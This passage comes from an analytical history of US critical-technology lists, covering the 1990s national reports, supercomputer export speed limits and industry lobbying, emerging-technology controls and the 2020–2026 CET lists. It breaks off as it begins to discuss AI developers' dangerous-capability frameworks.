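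Bimber and Popper went further in 1994 and questioned the concept of a critical technology itself. The 1995 report still did badly on their three tests. Its entries were too broad to support many decisions, its rule that a technology had to meet only one of eight criteria excluded little, and a different set of agencies might well have filled different gaps. The White House attempted a definition that year, tying a technology's importance to that of the larger system it belongs to. This definition is an improvement for a component such as a jet engine's turbine blade, but it leaves open which systems are important.

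Popper, one of the concept's main critics, then led the 1998 study and asked executives what they meant by "critical." This dealt with the problem of definition more honestly than another checklist would have, but the results were no narrower and included entries such as "software" and "materials."

### Lobbying or consensus

In 2023, NNCTA supported its charge about stakeholder interests by citing four earlier works, including those by Mogee and by Bimber and Popper, but gave no example of its own. Mogee's evaluation criticizes vagueness, fashion and excessive breadth, and a list can have all three faults without having been captured by stakeholders.

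Industries took part in the debate openly, advocating under their own names. The reports Mogee reviewed for the National Academy of Engineering included a 1987 list of key technologies from the Aerospace Industries Association and three reports from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer companies. The National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors, which Congress had set up with members from companies and agencies, urged the semiconductor industry to lead its own recovery but addressed its recommendations to the government.

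Evidence of capture would instead be a case in which a company or association asked for an entry and the panel added or reworded it for reasons its experts did not share. Neither Mogee's evaluation nor GAO's audit describes such a case. GAO found that private associations had supplied the panel with information, which gave them an opportunity to lobby, but it did not find that they had asked for anything. Lobbying by telephone would have left little trace, and GAO was investigating a different question, so the lack of such a finding is only moderate evidence that no lobbying took place.

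Firms also had little reason to lobby over the national list, because a place on it brought no money by itself. A firm that wanted federal money could apply to a programme such as the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of early research with companies. The political fight was over those programmes. According to *From Technology Politics to Technology Policy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, many conservatives in the Congress of 1995 and 1996 attacked them as "corporate welfare", and critics feared that politicians would choose which firms to help. An AI developer has far more at stake in a capability threshold, so the lack of documented lobbying over these reports is little reason to expect that developers won't lobby over thresholds.

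Interests can also shape a list without any lobbying. The government's 1995 report had categories for energy, environmental quality, living systems and transportation. None of these was among the five areas in the 1998 report, which drew on company executives. This is probably partly because nearly every industry uses software and only some use biotechnology. But the executives' answers changed when they spoke as members of the public, so their position also affected what they named.

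NNCTA noted that the committees behind such lists have to balance the interests that come with each government agency's mission. The easiest way is to choose headings broad enough that every agency can find its own work under one of them. On the available evidence, these lists suffered from a comfortable consensus among people with a stake in the subject, but outright capture is unproven.

One proposed protection against special interests probably made the lists even broader. The first Bush administration wanted to support only "generic" technologies, meaning those useful in many products and industries. Mogee explained that this spread the benefits and made it less likely that particular interests would dominate the government's choices. But the policy also favoured entries such as advanced materials over anything specific enough to guide a budget. A more precise list would have been more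 useful, but companies would have had more reason to contest it.

### Who used the reports

Caroline Wagner and Steven Popper looked back on the series in a 2003 article in the *Journal of Forecasting*. The National Academies drew on that article when they concluded that the reports did not appear to have had a formal effect on federal technology policy, and added that the reports had led to no large multi-agency programme. Wagner and Popper's judgement carries some weight because both had worked on the 1998 report, and people rarely play down the influence of their own work.

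Congress had tried to make the list matter. A December 1991 law, codified as *Critical technology strategies* (1991), ordered the President to write a multiyear research strategy for each critical technology he designated, starting with those on the panel's list. Because the President made the designations, he could decide how much work the list created. If any strategies followed, they did not produce the kind of large joint programme that the National Academies looked for.

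Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, did get such a programme. It was not a focus of the 1998 report, but at about that time OSTP began the discussions that led a few years later to the National Nanotechnology Initiative. This is weak evidence that the report failed as a forecast, because executives describing what their firms depend on now are unlikely to dwell on a field that is still mostly in laboratories. It is better evidence that the reports did not guide decisions, because OSTP commissioned the 1998 report but found one of its biggest new priorities by another route.

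The Defense Department's list had a more definite use. GAO reported that the department used it to plan investment in research and future weapons. The department compiled the list and controlled a large research budget, whereas the national panel could only advise.

According to the National Academies, people involved in the national reports said that federal agencies and state and local governments had also used the reports less formally, as a basis for policies. This is plausible, since a state deciding which industries to attract might well consult a free national survey. But the claim comes from people with a reason to make it, and the National Academies gave no example of a decision that would have gone differently without the reports.

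Branscomb, in Issues in Science and Technology, saw a legacy that outlasted enthusiasm for the lists. By 2003 the government was more comfortable investing in technology to help the economy grow, often in partnership with companies. The lists may have helped make this respectable, but they were not the only cause, because Congress had created the Advanced Technology Program in 1988, before the first national report.

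The remaining defence is that producing the list was worthwhile whatever it said. The executives whom RAND interviewed generally saw value in a national review, and many wanted the government to bring companies together early to discuss shared problems and standards. Popper argued that government and companies would be more likely to act on the results if they had helped produce them. The 1991 panel's members had also valued their discussions. But these benefits went mainly to the participants, who have few occasions to meet when a report appears only every two or three years.

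Popper and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the occasional list with continuing discussion among government, industry and universities. Popper admitted that earlier attempts had failed because of practical difficulties, but hoped that better telecommunications would help. The legal duty to report expired on 31 December 2000, and the panel ended with it. The National Academies later recommended a federal office to coordinate assessments of critical technologies.

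## Control lists with legal force: computers in the 1990s and "emerging technologies" after 2018

The national critical technologies reports had no legal force, but a company that ignores a control list can be prosecuted. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating US export law after a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained its computers. It was fined $8.5 million, the maximum. Whether such a sale needed a licence depended on the buyer and the computer's speed, measured as a single number.

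### A speed limit for computers

Fast computers help weapons designers replace some physical tests with calculation, so the US government controlled computer exports by speed, given in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The speed was theoretical because exporters calculated it from the machine's design instead of timing the machine on real work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a review for Congress, traces the limits back to 1992, when any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. Control was fairly simple then because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them.

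In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and buyers in countries such as Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. Most of the disputes were about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which a sale to those countries needed a licence.

| Change | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
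|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

### Why ordinary machines kept reaching the limit

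In *High Performance Computers* (2002), the Commerce Department explained that the key was to set the limit just above what risky buyers could obtain from other countries. The department did not try to set it at the speed where a computer became dangerous.

The August 2000 limit was only slightly above the speed of computers expected to be widely available within months. The fastest mass-market processor then ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected to sell one of 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn. It also expected eight-processor computers running at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. GAO reported that the White House set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Less than five months later, the White House announced a limit of 85,000.

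By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Even the slowest of these ran at 30 times the 1992 licensing threshold. The MCTL's microprocessor entries went out of date in the same way, but an outdated legal limit did more damage because it required companies to apply for a licence to sell ordinary office equipment.

Slower computers were still useful for weapons work after faster ones went on sale. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. In 2001 the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons concluded that a 10,000 MTOPS computer would significantly help Chinese designers looking for gaps in their weapons programmes. The civilian limit had risen above that speed two years earlier. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs, and defence officials told GAO that the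 market and the practical limits of control, not military uses, had determined the final limit.

The argument for this method is that a country gains little by refusing to sell what other countries will sell anyway. This is true only if other countries do sell it. In 1998 GAO found that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The main foreign competitors were based in Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had controls similar to the American ones. AI developers that measure only what a model adds to existing tools rely on the same argument, so they need to check what those tools can do.

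### Clusters of cheap machines

A buyer could avoid the limit by linking many computers that were each below it. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had built such clusters from off-the-shelf parts, reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit at the time. In December 2000 GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective, because it covered individual machines and could not stop a buyer from joining uncontrolled ones together. By then, an Indian computing centre that the US government considered a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster.

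MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or moved it between parts. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand.

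Clusters later became the main point of disagreement between Commerce and its auditors at GAO. In 2002 Commerce defended a higher limit by quoting GAO's finding that the controls were ineffective. GAO replied that a foreign laboratory still lost speed and spent effort when it built a cluster, and that the new limit let it avoid both by buying a finished machine. Both positions can be true, because a control that a determined buyer can evade may still slow the buyer down. The question was whether the delay justified the burden on exporters, and neither side had measured the delay.

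### The letter that raised the limit

Since 1997 the law had required the President to justify each increase to Congress. The justification had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US national security.

In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, and that each server would run at about 190,000 MTOPS. They also said China was the important long-term market and foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same. In December the President's report to Congress repeated the prediction about the servers and named ten companies that would make them.

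GAO contacted all ten. As of May 2002, only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Company representatives said there was neither the software nor the demand for such powerful machines. Commerce could have checked the prediction with a formal study of foreign supply. Its officials said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials also said the department lacked the resources.

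The existing limit blocked few sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. According to the Defense Department, Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year.

Commerce replied that the letter was not the only reason for its review, since most countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop controlling computers entirely. However, the officials who prepared the President's report confirmed to the auditors that the letter had prompted the formal effort to raise the limit. Commerce also conceded that the market for the new servers might not have grown as quickly as expected. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps, but still thought that governments could no longer control fast computers effectively.

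This is much stronger evidence of capture than anything in the record of the MCTL or the national critical technologies reports. The companies that stood to gain asked for the change and supplied the main facts in its favour, and those facts were wrong. Raising the limit from 85,000 could still have been correct, even though the decision was poorly justified. Computers were getting faster, as the industry said, though it got the timing wrong, and GAO was judging whether the President had met the legal requirements for a justification.

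GAO had made similar complaints for years. The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study that drew on information from computer companies, and GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion that fast computers were uncontrollable. When officials later defended the July 1999 limits, GAO could not assess their reasons because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The President's August 2000 report covered 22 of 172 known military uses. GAO also judged the January 2001 increase inadequately justified. The audits did not stop the next increase because the White House was not required to satisfy GAO first.

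### Changing the measure

The Stanford researchers concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but the government used it until April 2006. One reason was that Congress had written the measure into the 1997 law. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, which matters most in scientific work. For each processor, the exporter takes the maximum rate of such operations, *R*, in trillions per second, and multiplies it by a weight, *W*. The exporter then adds up the results:

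APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which traditional supercomputers use to work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all other processors. Exporting a computer that scored above 0.75 to China or Russia required a licence. An ordinary machine could therefore have three times the raw speed of a vector machine before it reached the limit. The bureau called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how ordinary machines performed relative to vector machines on real work.

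In *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the bureau showed how the formula treats clusters. A server with four ordinary processors, each capable of 0.0052 trillion operations per second, scores 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4, or 0.00624. If a laboratory links 256 of these servers with standard Ethernet cables, the cluster still scores 0.00624, because exporters count only the fastest server. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of equally fast processors scores about 1.6, more than twice the limit, because Cray designed a special internal network to connect them.

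The old rules had treated clusters the same way, so the new formula did not close the gap that GAO had found. The bureau acknowledged that Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's fastest computers. It chose to control the specialised machines that only a few companies could make and stopped trying to control total computing power. This made the rule easier to enforce, but it covered less of what the government had originally worried about.

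The advisory committee, which included industry representatives, developed the formula, supported its adoption abroad and drafted the guide. The government had good reason to consult engineers at computer companies, because they understood the machines better than most officials did. But a lower weight for ordinary processors would have helped exporters as much as a higher limit, and far fewer outsiders would have noticed. The government had some independent evidence, because the Defense and Energy Departments had assessed their own needs and run benchmark tests in 2004.

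### How the Wassenaar Arrangement revises its list

The new formula also needed agreement from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who keep a common list of dual-use goods and revise it every year. A government proposes a change, technical experts from the member countries discuss it, and the members adopt it at their annual meeting in December if none of them objects. Each government then puts the change into its own law. The United States proposed the 0.75 limit in April 2005, the members accepted it that December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006.

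Under a common list, exporters in different countries face the same limit, so a government that tightens its rules does not simply hand sales to its allies' companies. This protection is incomplete because, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, each government still makes its own licensing decisions, and one member may sell an item after another has refused to.

The yearly cycle was too slow for computers. Between February 2000 and January 2002, the United States raised its limit four times. By then, American companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to China without a licence, while the common limit was still 28,000. Other members complained, and State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make later agreements harder. Commerce argued that the United States had kept the common limit and merely created an exception for certain countries. GAO answered that the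 practical effect was the same, and that not every member's rules allowed such exceptions.

Consensus also gives every member a veto. At the December 2001 meeting, the European Union proposed dropping the computer speed limit, and most members favoured removing controls on computers. The United States refused, partly because of the 1997 law, so the limit remained. A veto can also keep a new technology off the list, and Russia, one of the countries the American limits targeted, is a member. Consensus therefore protects existing entries from commercial pressure better than it helps members add new ones.

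### Fourteen categories and four toxins

In 2018 Congress worried that new technologies were not getting onto the control list soon enough, whereas the worry in the 1990s had been that old entries stayed on it too long. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security, but did not define either term. The government had to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. At a minimum, Commerce had to require a licence for exports of these technologies to countries under a US embargo.

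In November 2018 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which listed 14 broad categories, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, robotics and hypersonics. The AI category alone had 11 examples, among them speech recognition, machine translation, game playing, voice cloning and AI chips. The bureau wanted to identify specific technologies within the categories rather than control everything in them, and it asked the public how to define "emerging" and what criteria to use.

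Companies had 30 days to reply. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018), described the task as identifying "undefined emerging technologies for non-specific national security concerns". It warned that listing a technology could bring new limits on sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States and compulsory government filings for some foreign investments. A listing might therefore affect a start-up even if it exported nothing.

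In August 2020 the bureau published a second notice to ask how to define and identify foundational technologies. Some respondents wanted specific parameters, but the bureau later decided that the ones they suggested did not meaningfully separate foundational technologies from emerging ones. JD Supra (2022) reported that industry remained worried about the lack of clear guidance.

Meanwhile the bureau added technologies to the control list without defining either term, and the additions were much narrower than the 14 categories. In August 2022, for example, it added technology for developing and producing combustors for a type of engine that could power rockets and hypersonic vehicles (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

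The bureau gave up the distinction in May 2022, after four marine toxins proved hard to classify. The toxins occur in nature, so they were hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to produce and purify, and those methods could count as emerging. A technology might also be well established at one company and still in development at another. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and said it would call all of them "Section 1758 technologies" from then on. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that this policy change appeared in an otherwise routine proposal about toxins.

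The Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) added the toxins to the control list in January 2023, more than four years after the first notice. The Australia Group is an informal group of countries that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Biotechnology was the first of the 14 categories in the first notice, but none of the biotechnology comments specifically addressed export controls on marine toxins. The broad category had not helped the bureau find the toxins it eventually controlled.

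### An unfulfilled duty or a sensible restraint

Critics in Congress thought the Commerce Department had failed to carry out its duty. Congress had ordered it to identify technologies essential to national security, and years later it had no definitions and only a modest set of narrow controls. The delay also affected the government's screening of foreign investments in American companies. Technologies identified under section 1758 automatically count as critical in that screening, so it could miss a technology that Commerce left out.

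The Commerce Department and industry thought that controls on narrow items, preferably agreed with allies, worked better than a broad list. A licence requirement for all speech recognition, for example, would have covered software in ordinary telephones. A control that only one country applies may also move business abroad without keeping the technology from anyone. For that reason, the law required Commerce to consider how a control would affect the technology's spread. The computer export limits of the 1990s support this argument, because allies' complaints and foreign computer clusters both made it harder for the United States to act alone.

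This defence explains why the controls were narrow better than it explains why they came slowly. The bureau blamed part of the delay on a distinction that the law had never required it to draw. It also did not always wait for allies. It proposed the toxin controls although the Australia Group had not listed those toxins, and it was prepared to control them alone. An agency can therefore write a narrow entry quickly even without agreement abroad.

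Neither side could show which approach had done more to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. GAO had reported in 2007 that neither Commerce nor the State Department systematically assessed whether its export controls worked. Without such assessments, it is hard to tell whether a short list reflects careful selection or neglect.

### What changes when a list has legal force

Computer exporters had to know the speed above which a computer needed a licence, whereas licensing officials could do their work without reading the MCTL. After the government raised the speed limits in January 1996, it issued far fewer computer export licences, down from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to GAO. The new rules also made exporters responsible for judging whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, which officials had previously decided. Exporters sometimes had to do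 this without information that only the government had.

Companies lobbied over the limit even though their immediate losses were small. McLoughlin and Fergusson found that in 2004 China bought about 3% of American computer exports, and that licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology bound for China were worth $35 million. The industry cared more about China as a future market. Computer companies had to persuade the government to raise the limit, whereas an AI developer that wrote its own threshold can change it without outside consent, unless a law prevents this.

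The computer limit was a precise number, which made the lobbying easier to expose. Industry had predicted that companies would sell machines of a particular speed by a particular date, so auditors could test the prediction by contacting ten manufacturers. If the rule had covered any computer that gave "significant" help to a weapons programme, exporters could have argued that a 190,000 MTOPS machine did not, and the auditors would have had no comparable way to check. Governments have since based some AI rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is also a number and can go out of date as the computer limits did.

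## New national priority lists, 2020 to 2026

While the Commerce Department was still asking companies what an "emerging technology" was, the White House returned to the kind of broad national list that Congress had stopped requiring in 2000. Its *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) ended with a one-page annex listing 20 technology areas in alphabetical order. Federal agencies had named these areas to National Security Council staff as priorities for their own missions.

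In the strategy, the White House accepted that the United States could not lead in every aspect of every technology, and it described three tiers. The country would lead in the highest-priority areas, work as an equal with its allies in other high-priority areas, and only manage the risks in the rest. But the annex did not assign any technology to a tier. It listed both semiconductors and agricultural technologies, and an agency could not tell from it which mattered more.

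### Four editions of the CET list

| Edition | Compilers | Areas | Subfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Agencies, through National Security Council staff | 20 | None |
| February 2022 | A subcommittee with experts from 18 agencies and White House offices | 19 | 103 |
| February 2024 | The same subcommittee | 18 | 122 |
| August 2026 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | 14 | 87 |

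The number of areas has fallen with every edition. The drop means little by itself, because compilers can shorten a list by merging headings, as the Defense Department did around 1990.

The 2022 edition took a year to compile. C4ISRNET's *White House recognizes hypersonics, directed energy as critical technologies* (2022) reported five new areas: hypersonics, directed energy, renewable energy, nuclear energy and financial technology. Some of these were partly relabelled, since the 2020 list already had headings for energy and for distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The new list dropped agriculture and public health, two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. This may be because the National Science and Technology Council wanted to focus on core technologies instead of their applications, but the list still included sensors for specific applications in transport, health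 care and buildings. It also had a heading for "Networked Sensors and Sensing" that had no subfields and nearly repeated another heading. This was probably an editing mistake, and it remained until the next edition.

*White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) describes most of the 2024 changes as refinements. Satellite navigation and precise timing got their own heading, and renewable and nuclear energy were combined under one. Generative AI appeared for the first time, more than a year after ChatGPT launched. The 2022 edition had entries for deep learning and reinforcement learning but none for large language models.

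The 2026 edition is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). According to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), no administration had published a strategy by that name since 1995, the year of the third national critical technologies report. The appendix came 30 months after the previous edition, six months past the two-year limit. In 2020 the White House had promised annual reviews.

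This time the White House did cut the list's content, although by less than the drop in headings suggests. It merged materials into manufacturing and autonomous systems into AI, which accounts for two of the four lost headings. It also broke up the heading for human-machine interfaces and moved brain-computer interfaces to computing. Only gas turbine engines lost their heading without an obvious successor. But clean energy shrank to nuclear energy, and CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* lists cloud services, data centres, batteries and virtual reality among the other removals. The number of subfields fell by more than a quarter.

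Post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, was on the 2022 list, missing from the 2024 one and back in 2026, though CADE also describes it as a new entry. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 edition explains why it was removed or restored. The 2026 strategy also does not describe how OSTP chose the entries or which agencies proposed them, so outsiders know less about how this edition was compiled than about the previous two.

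Press reports disagree on the number of areas in the White House strategy's critical technology list. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* gives 15, but the appendix has 14. According to MeriTalk, these are the 12 technologies in the body of the strategy plus biotechnology and quantum information.

### The AI entry

Most of the 12 subfields under AI and autonomy are abilities that the United States wants to have before its rivals do. They include swarms of cooperating machines, robotics and "autonomous command and control". A few concern safety instead. "Interpretability and control" covers research into how a model reaches its outputs and how people can restrain it. "Adversarial robustness and AI security" covers protection against attempts to manipulate or compromise AI systems.

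Safety research has been on the list since 2022, when "safe and/or secure AI" was one of the seven AI subfields. The 2024 edition had two safety entries. One of them, "AI assurance and assessment techniques", covers methods that capability thresholds depend on, but it has no clear equivalent in 2026.

Little can be inferred from the omission, though, because the White House says the subfields "illustrate" each area and "are not meant to be comprehensive". The Next Web reported that Patrick Tucker, a journalist at Nextgov, called it a huge oversight to leave out open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. In response, The Next Web pointed to the same caveat and to a promised AI plan in which open weights could still appear. This is a fair defence, but if any missing subfield might be included anyway, nobody can distinguish a deliberate exclusion from an oversight, and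 the list fails Bimber and Popper's test that a definition should leave things out.

The entry also sets no balance between building powerful systems and controlling them. An agency could follow it by spending its whole AI budget on either drone swarms or interpretability. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House acknowledges that artificial general intelligence could bring fundamentally new threats as well as opportunities. It responds by calling for the United States to lead in the technology. It rejects "halting technological progress" as a way to become resilient, whereas a frontier safety framework starts from the possibility that a developer might have to stop.

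### More lists, and one much shorter

In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, counted 78 such lists from the previous five years (Maykish, Kukura and Ellis, *What's in a Tech List?*). They came from governments, banks, universities and investors. Half were from the United States, and none of those was "the list" that government and industry could both use to decide where to put their resources. The Pentagon's lists served its own missions, companies' lists followed business opportunities, and the White House had not designed the CET list to drive policy or funding.

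A second survey, SCSP's *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, found 112 more lists that organisations had published or updated since 2022. Some of the 112 are new editions of old lists, so the two figures do not add up to 190 separate lists.

SCSP counted how often each technology appeared and treated the totals as a measure of what countries and industries cared about. In 2022, American government lists and lists by other American organisations shared four of their five most common technologies: AI, biotechnology, energy, and autonomy and robotics. By 2024 the share of American entries that mentioned AI applications had risen from 12% to 22%, while mentions of advanced networks had fallen by 57%. Language models improved greatly in those two years, but networks did not lose half their importance, so part of the shift is probably fashion, as Mogee had suspected of the 1991 lists.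 The totals also depend on how SCSP sorted the entries. For example, it found no financial technology on any recent government list, although the 2024 CET list included digital payments.

In November 2025 the Defense Department cut its list from 14 areas to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, argued that having 14 priorities amounted to having none. The earlier list had three groups. AIP describes one as specific to defence, such as hypersonics, and another as areas for "effective adoption", such as microelectronics and renewable energy.

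The six entries still cover more than six fields, since one combines quantum technology with battlefield information. But the department left out fields with strong supporters, including space and microelectronics. Nine months later the White House named space as one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and AI. Two parts of one administration, both concerned with military advantage, disagreed about whether space was a top priority. They may have meant different things by "priority", since a technology can be vital to the armed forces without needing extra attention from the research office. Either way, a satellite company would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two documents.

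### Europe and Australia

The European Commission and the Australian government each set a more definite next step for their lists. In October 2023 the Commission recommended ten critical technology areas to EU member states. It chose them by considering how far a technology could transform other fields, whether it had both civilian and military uses, and whether it could be used to violate human rights. The Commission identified four areas as the most sensitive (advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies) and asked member states to assess the risks in those four jointly with the Commission by the end of the year.

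Australia's first list, in 2021, had 63 technologies. The government consulted the public in 2022 and, in May 2023, replaced the 2021 list with seven broad fields, including AI, biotechnology and clean energy. It linked the new list to a promise to invest A$1 billion in critical technologies through its National Reconstruction Fund.

The European list is closer to a warning, while the Australian one mainly promotes industry. The Commission's method was more demanding because it required choosing which four of its ten areas needed attention first. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in three of those four: semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. This is some evidence that the ranking influenced policy, although these fields were also the obvious candidates and the United States had already restricted investment in them. Australia's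 list was linked to a fund, which gave companies a reason to care about it, but its seven fields are so broad that they exclude few technology firms that might apply.

### Which decisions cited the CET list

A policy that covers the same fields as the CET list is weak evidence that the list influenced it, because nearly every list includes AI and quantum technology. A policy can also influence the list. C4ISRNET noted that the list's 2022 edition closely reflected a plan that the Pentagon's head of research had signed a week earlier. A decision that refers to the list and would have been harder to make without it is stronger evidence of the list's influence.

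The clearest case is immigration. A national interest waiver lets some skilled immigrants apply for permanent residence without a job offer if their work is in the national interest. In January 2022 the immigration service told its officers to give particular weight to advanced degrees in critical and emerging technologies, and officers consult the White House's list to identify those technologies, according to the National Law Review.

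The Institute for Progress' *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process* reports that science and engineering applicants filed 9,260 waiver petitions in the 2019 fiscal year and 20,950 in 2023, while the total for the wider visa category fell slightly. The list does not explain the whole increase, because two other things changed. The same guidance made clear that applicants did not have to be at the very top of their field, though many lawyers had assumed they did, and from January 2023 applicants could pay for a faster decision. Working in a listed field did not guarantee approval either. The service refused 2,120 waiver petitions in 2023, up from 320 in 2019. Isolating the list's effect would require comparing similar applicants inside and outside the listed fields.

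President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made the link more formal. It defined critical and emerging technologies as those on the February 2022 list and any later update by the same council (Federal Register, 2023). The council's February 2024 update therefore changed the reach of the order's visa provisions without an amendment to the order. Linking the definition to the list keeps a rule current, but it also gives legal weight to entries whose compilers had warned against reading them as priorities. The arrangement ended when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (DLG, *Biden Administration Takes Steps to Maintain STEM Talent in the US*).

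The White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), which sets out where the government would focus its work in international standards bodies, also cites the list. But it needed a shorter list, so it makes its own selection of eight areas and adds six applications, including biobanking and critical minerals, that were not headings on the CET list. One of the eight areas, navigation and timing, was then only a subfield of space technology on the CET list. It became a full heading the next year, so the strategy may have influenced the list in this case.

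Research funding is a weaker case. The National Science and Technology Council had warned against using the list for it, and Ambrose noted that the White House usually sets research budget priorities in a separate annual memorandum. The August 2026 strategy keeps that division but links some of the listed areas to funding. For early and middle stages of development, it recommends partnerships with companies and suggests starting with areas such as AI, quantum, nuclear, biotechnology and space. For later stages, it suggests relying more on private firms, perhaps in fields such as communications and advanced manufacturing. No earlier edition came as close to filling in the 2020 tiers. Agencies have had less than four months to act on the strategy.

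The evidence that the list shaped investment screening is weaker still. Arnold & Porter's *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2022) predicted that the list would help guide export controls and the committee that reviews foreign investments. But the committee's definition of a critical technology follows the control lists, not the CET list. The White House now also wants to refine limits on American investment abroad in AI, quantum systems, semiconductors, supercomputers and hypersonics. All five are in the August 2026 appendix, but the limits could exist without the list because they belong to a separate programme that Congress wrote into law in 2025.

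### A signal or a way to avoid choosing

The White House has mostly defended the list as a signal. When the 2024 edition came out, Stephen Welby of OSTP called it a useful resource for working with allies (White House, 2024). Allies who use the same headings can at least agree on what they are discussing, much as the MCTL's headings helped the Defense Security Service sort its reports. The White House gave no example of an ally that had changed a policy because of the list.

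A priority list meant to coordinate allies may also show an adversary where to compete. *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, called the August 2026 strategy a "battle map". It interpreted the shorter list as a decision to concentrate limited resources on a few key points instead of covering as many technologies as possible. It also warned that supply chains might split into rival camps if the United States persuaded its allies to adopt common technology security standards.

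Maykish and colleagues thought China had made better use of its own lists by turning them into plans backed by laws and incentives. They pointed out that China's most valuable start-ups shifted towards AI and cars after the government made those industries a priority. But American start-ups moved towards AI in the same years without such a plan, so the Chinese figures do not separate the effect of a government list from the effect of a promising market.

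Michael's objection to the Pentagon's 14 priorities applies equally to the White House's 14 areas, and it is strongest where resources are limited. A research agency that can afford three new programmes gets little help from a list of 14 areas and 87 subfields. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) contrasted the dozen technologies in the strategy's main text with its three-page appendix.

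The objection is weaker for visas. An immigration officer only has to check whether an applicant's field is on the list, and admitting a battery engineer does not mean turning away a laser specialist, at least until annual green card limits are reached. A broad list therefore suits visa decisions fairly well. AI safeguards are more like the research budget, because testers have limited time and each additional dangerous capability needs its own threat model and tests. A developer could easily name 14 dangerous capabilities if it did not have to say which ones it would test for and how it would respond to the results.

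## How AI developers chose which capabilities to call dangerous, 2023 to 2025

The first lists of dangerous AI capabilities were much shorter than the White House's lists of desirable technologies. Anthropic named two sources of catastrophe in September 2023, OpenAI named four categories of risk that December, and Google DeepMind named four in May 2024. All three companies were writing rules for their own products, so each entry would require them to run more tests and perhaps delay a release.

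### The first three frameworks

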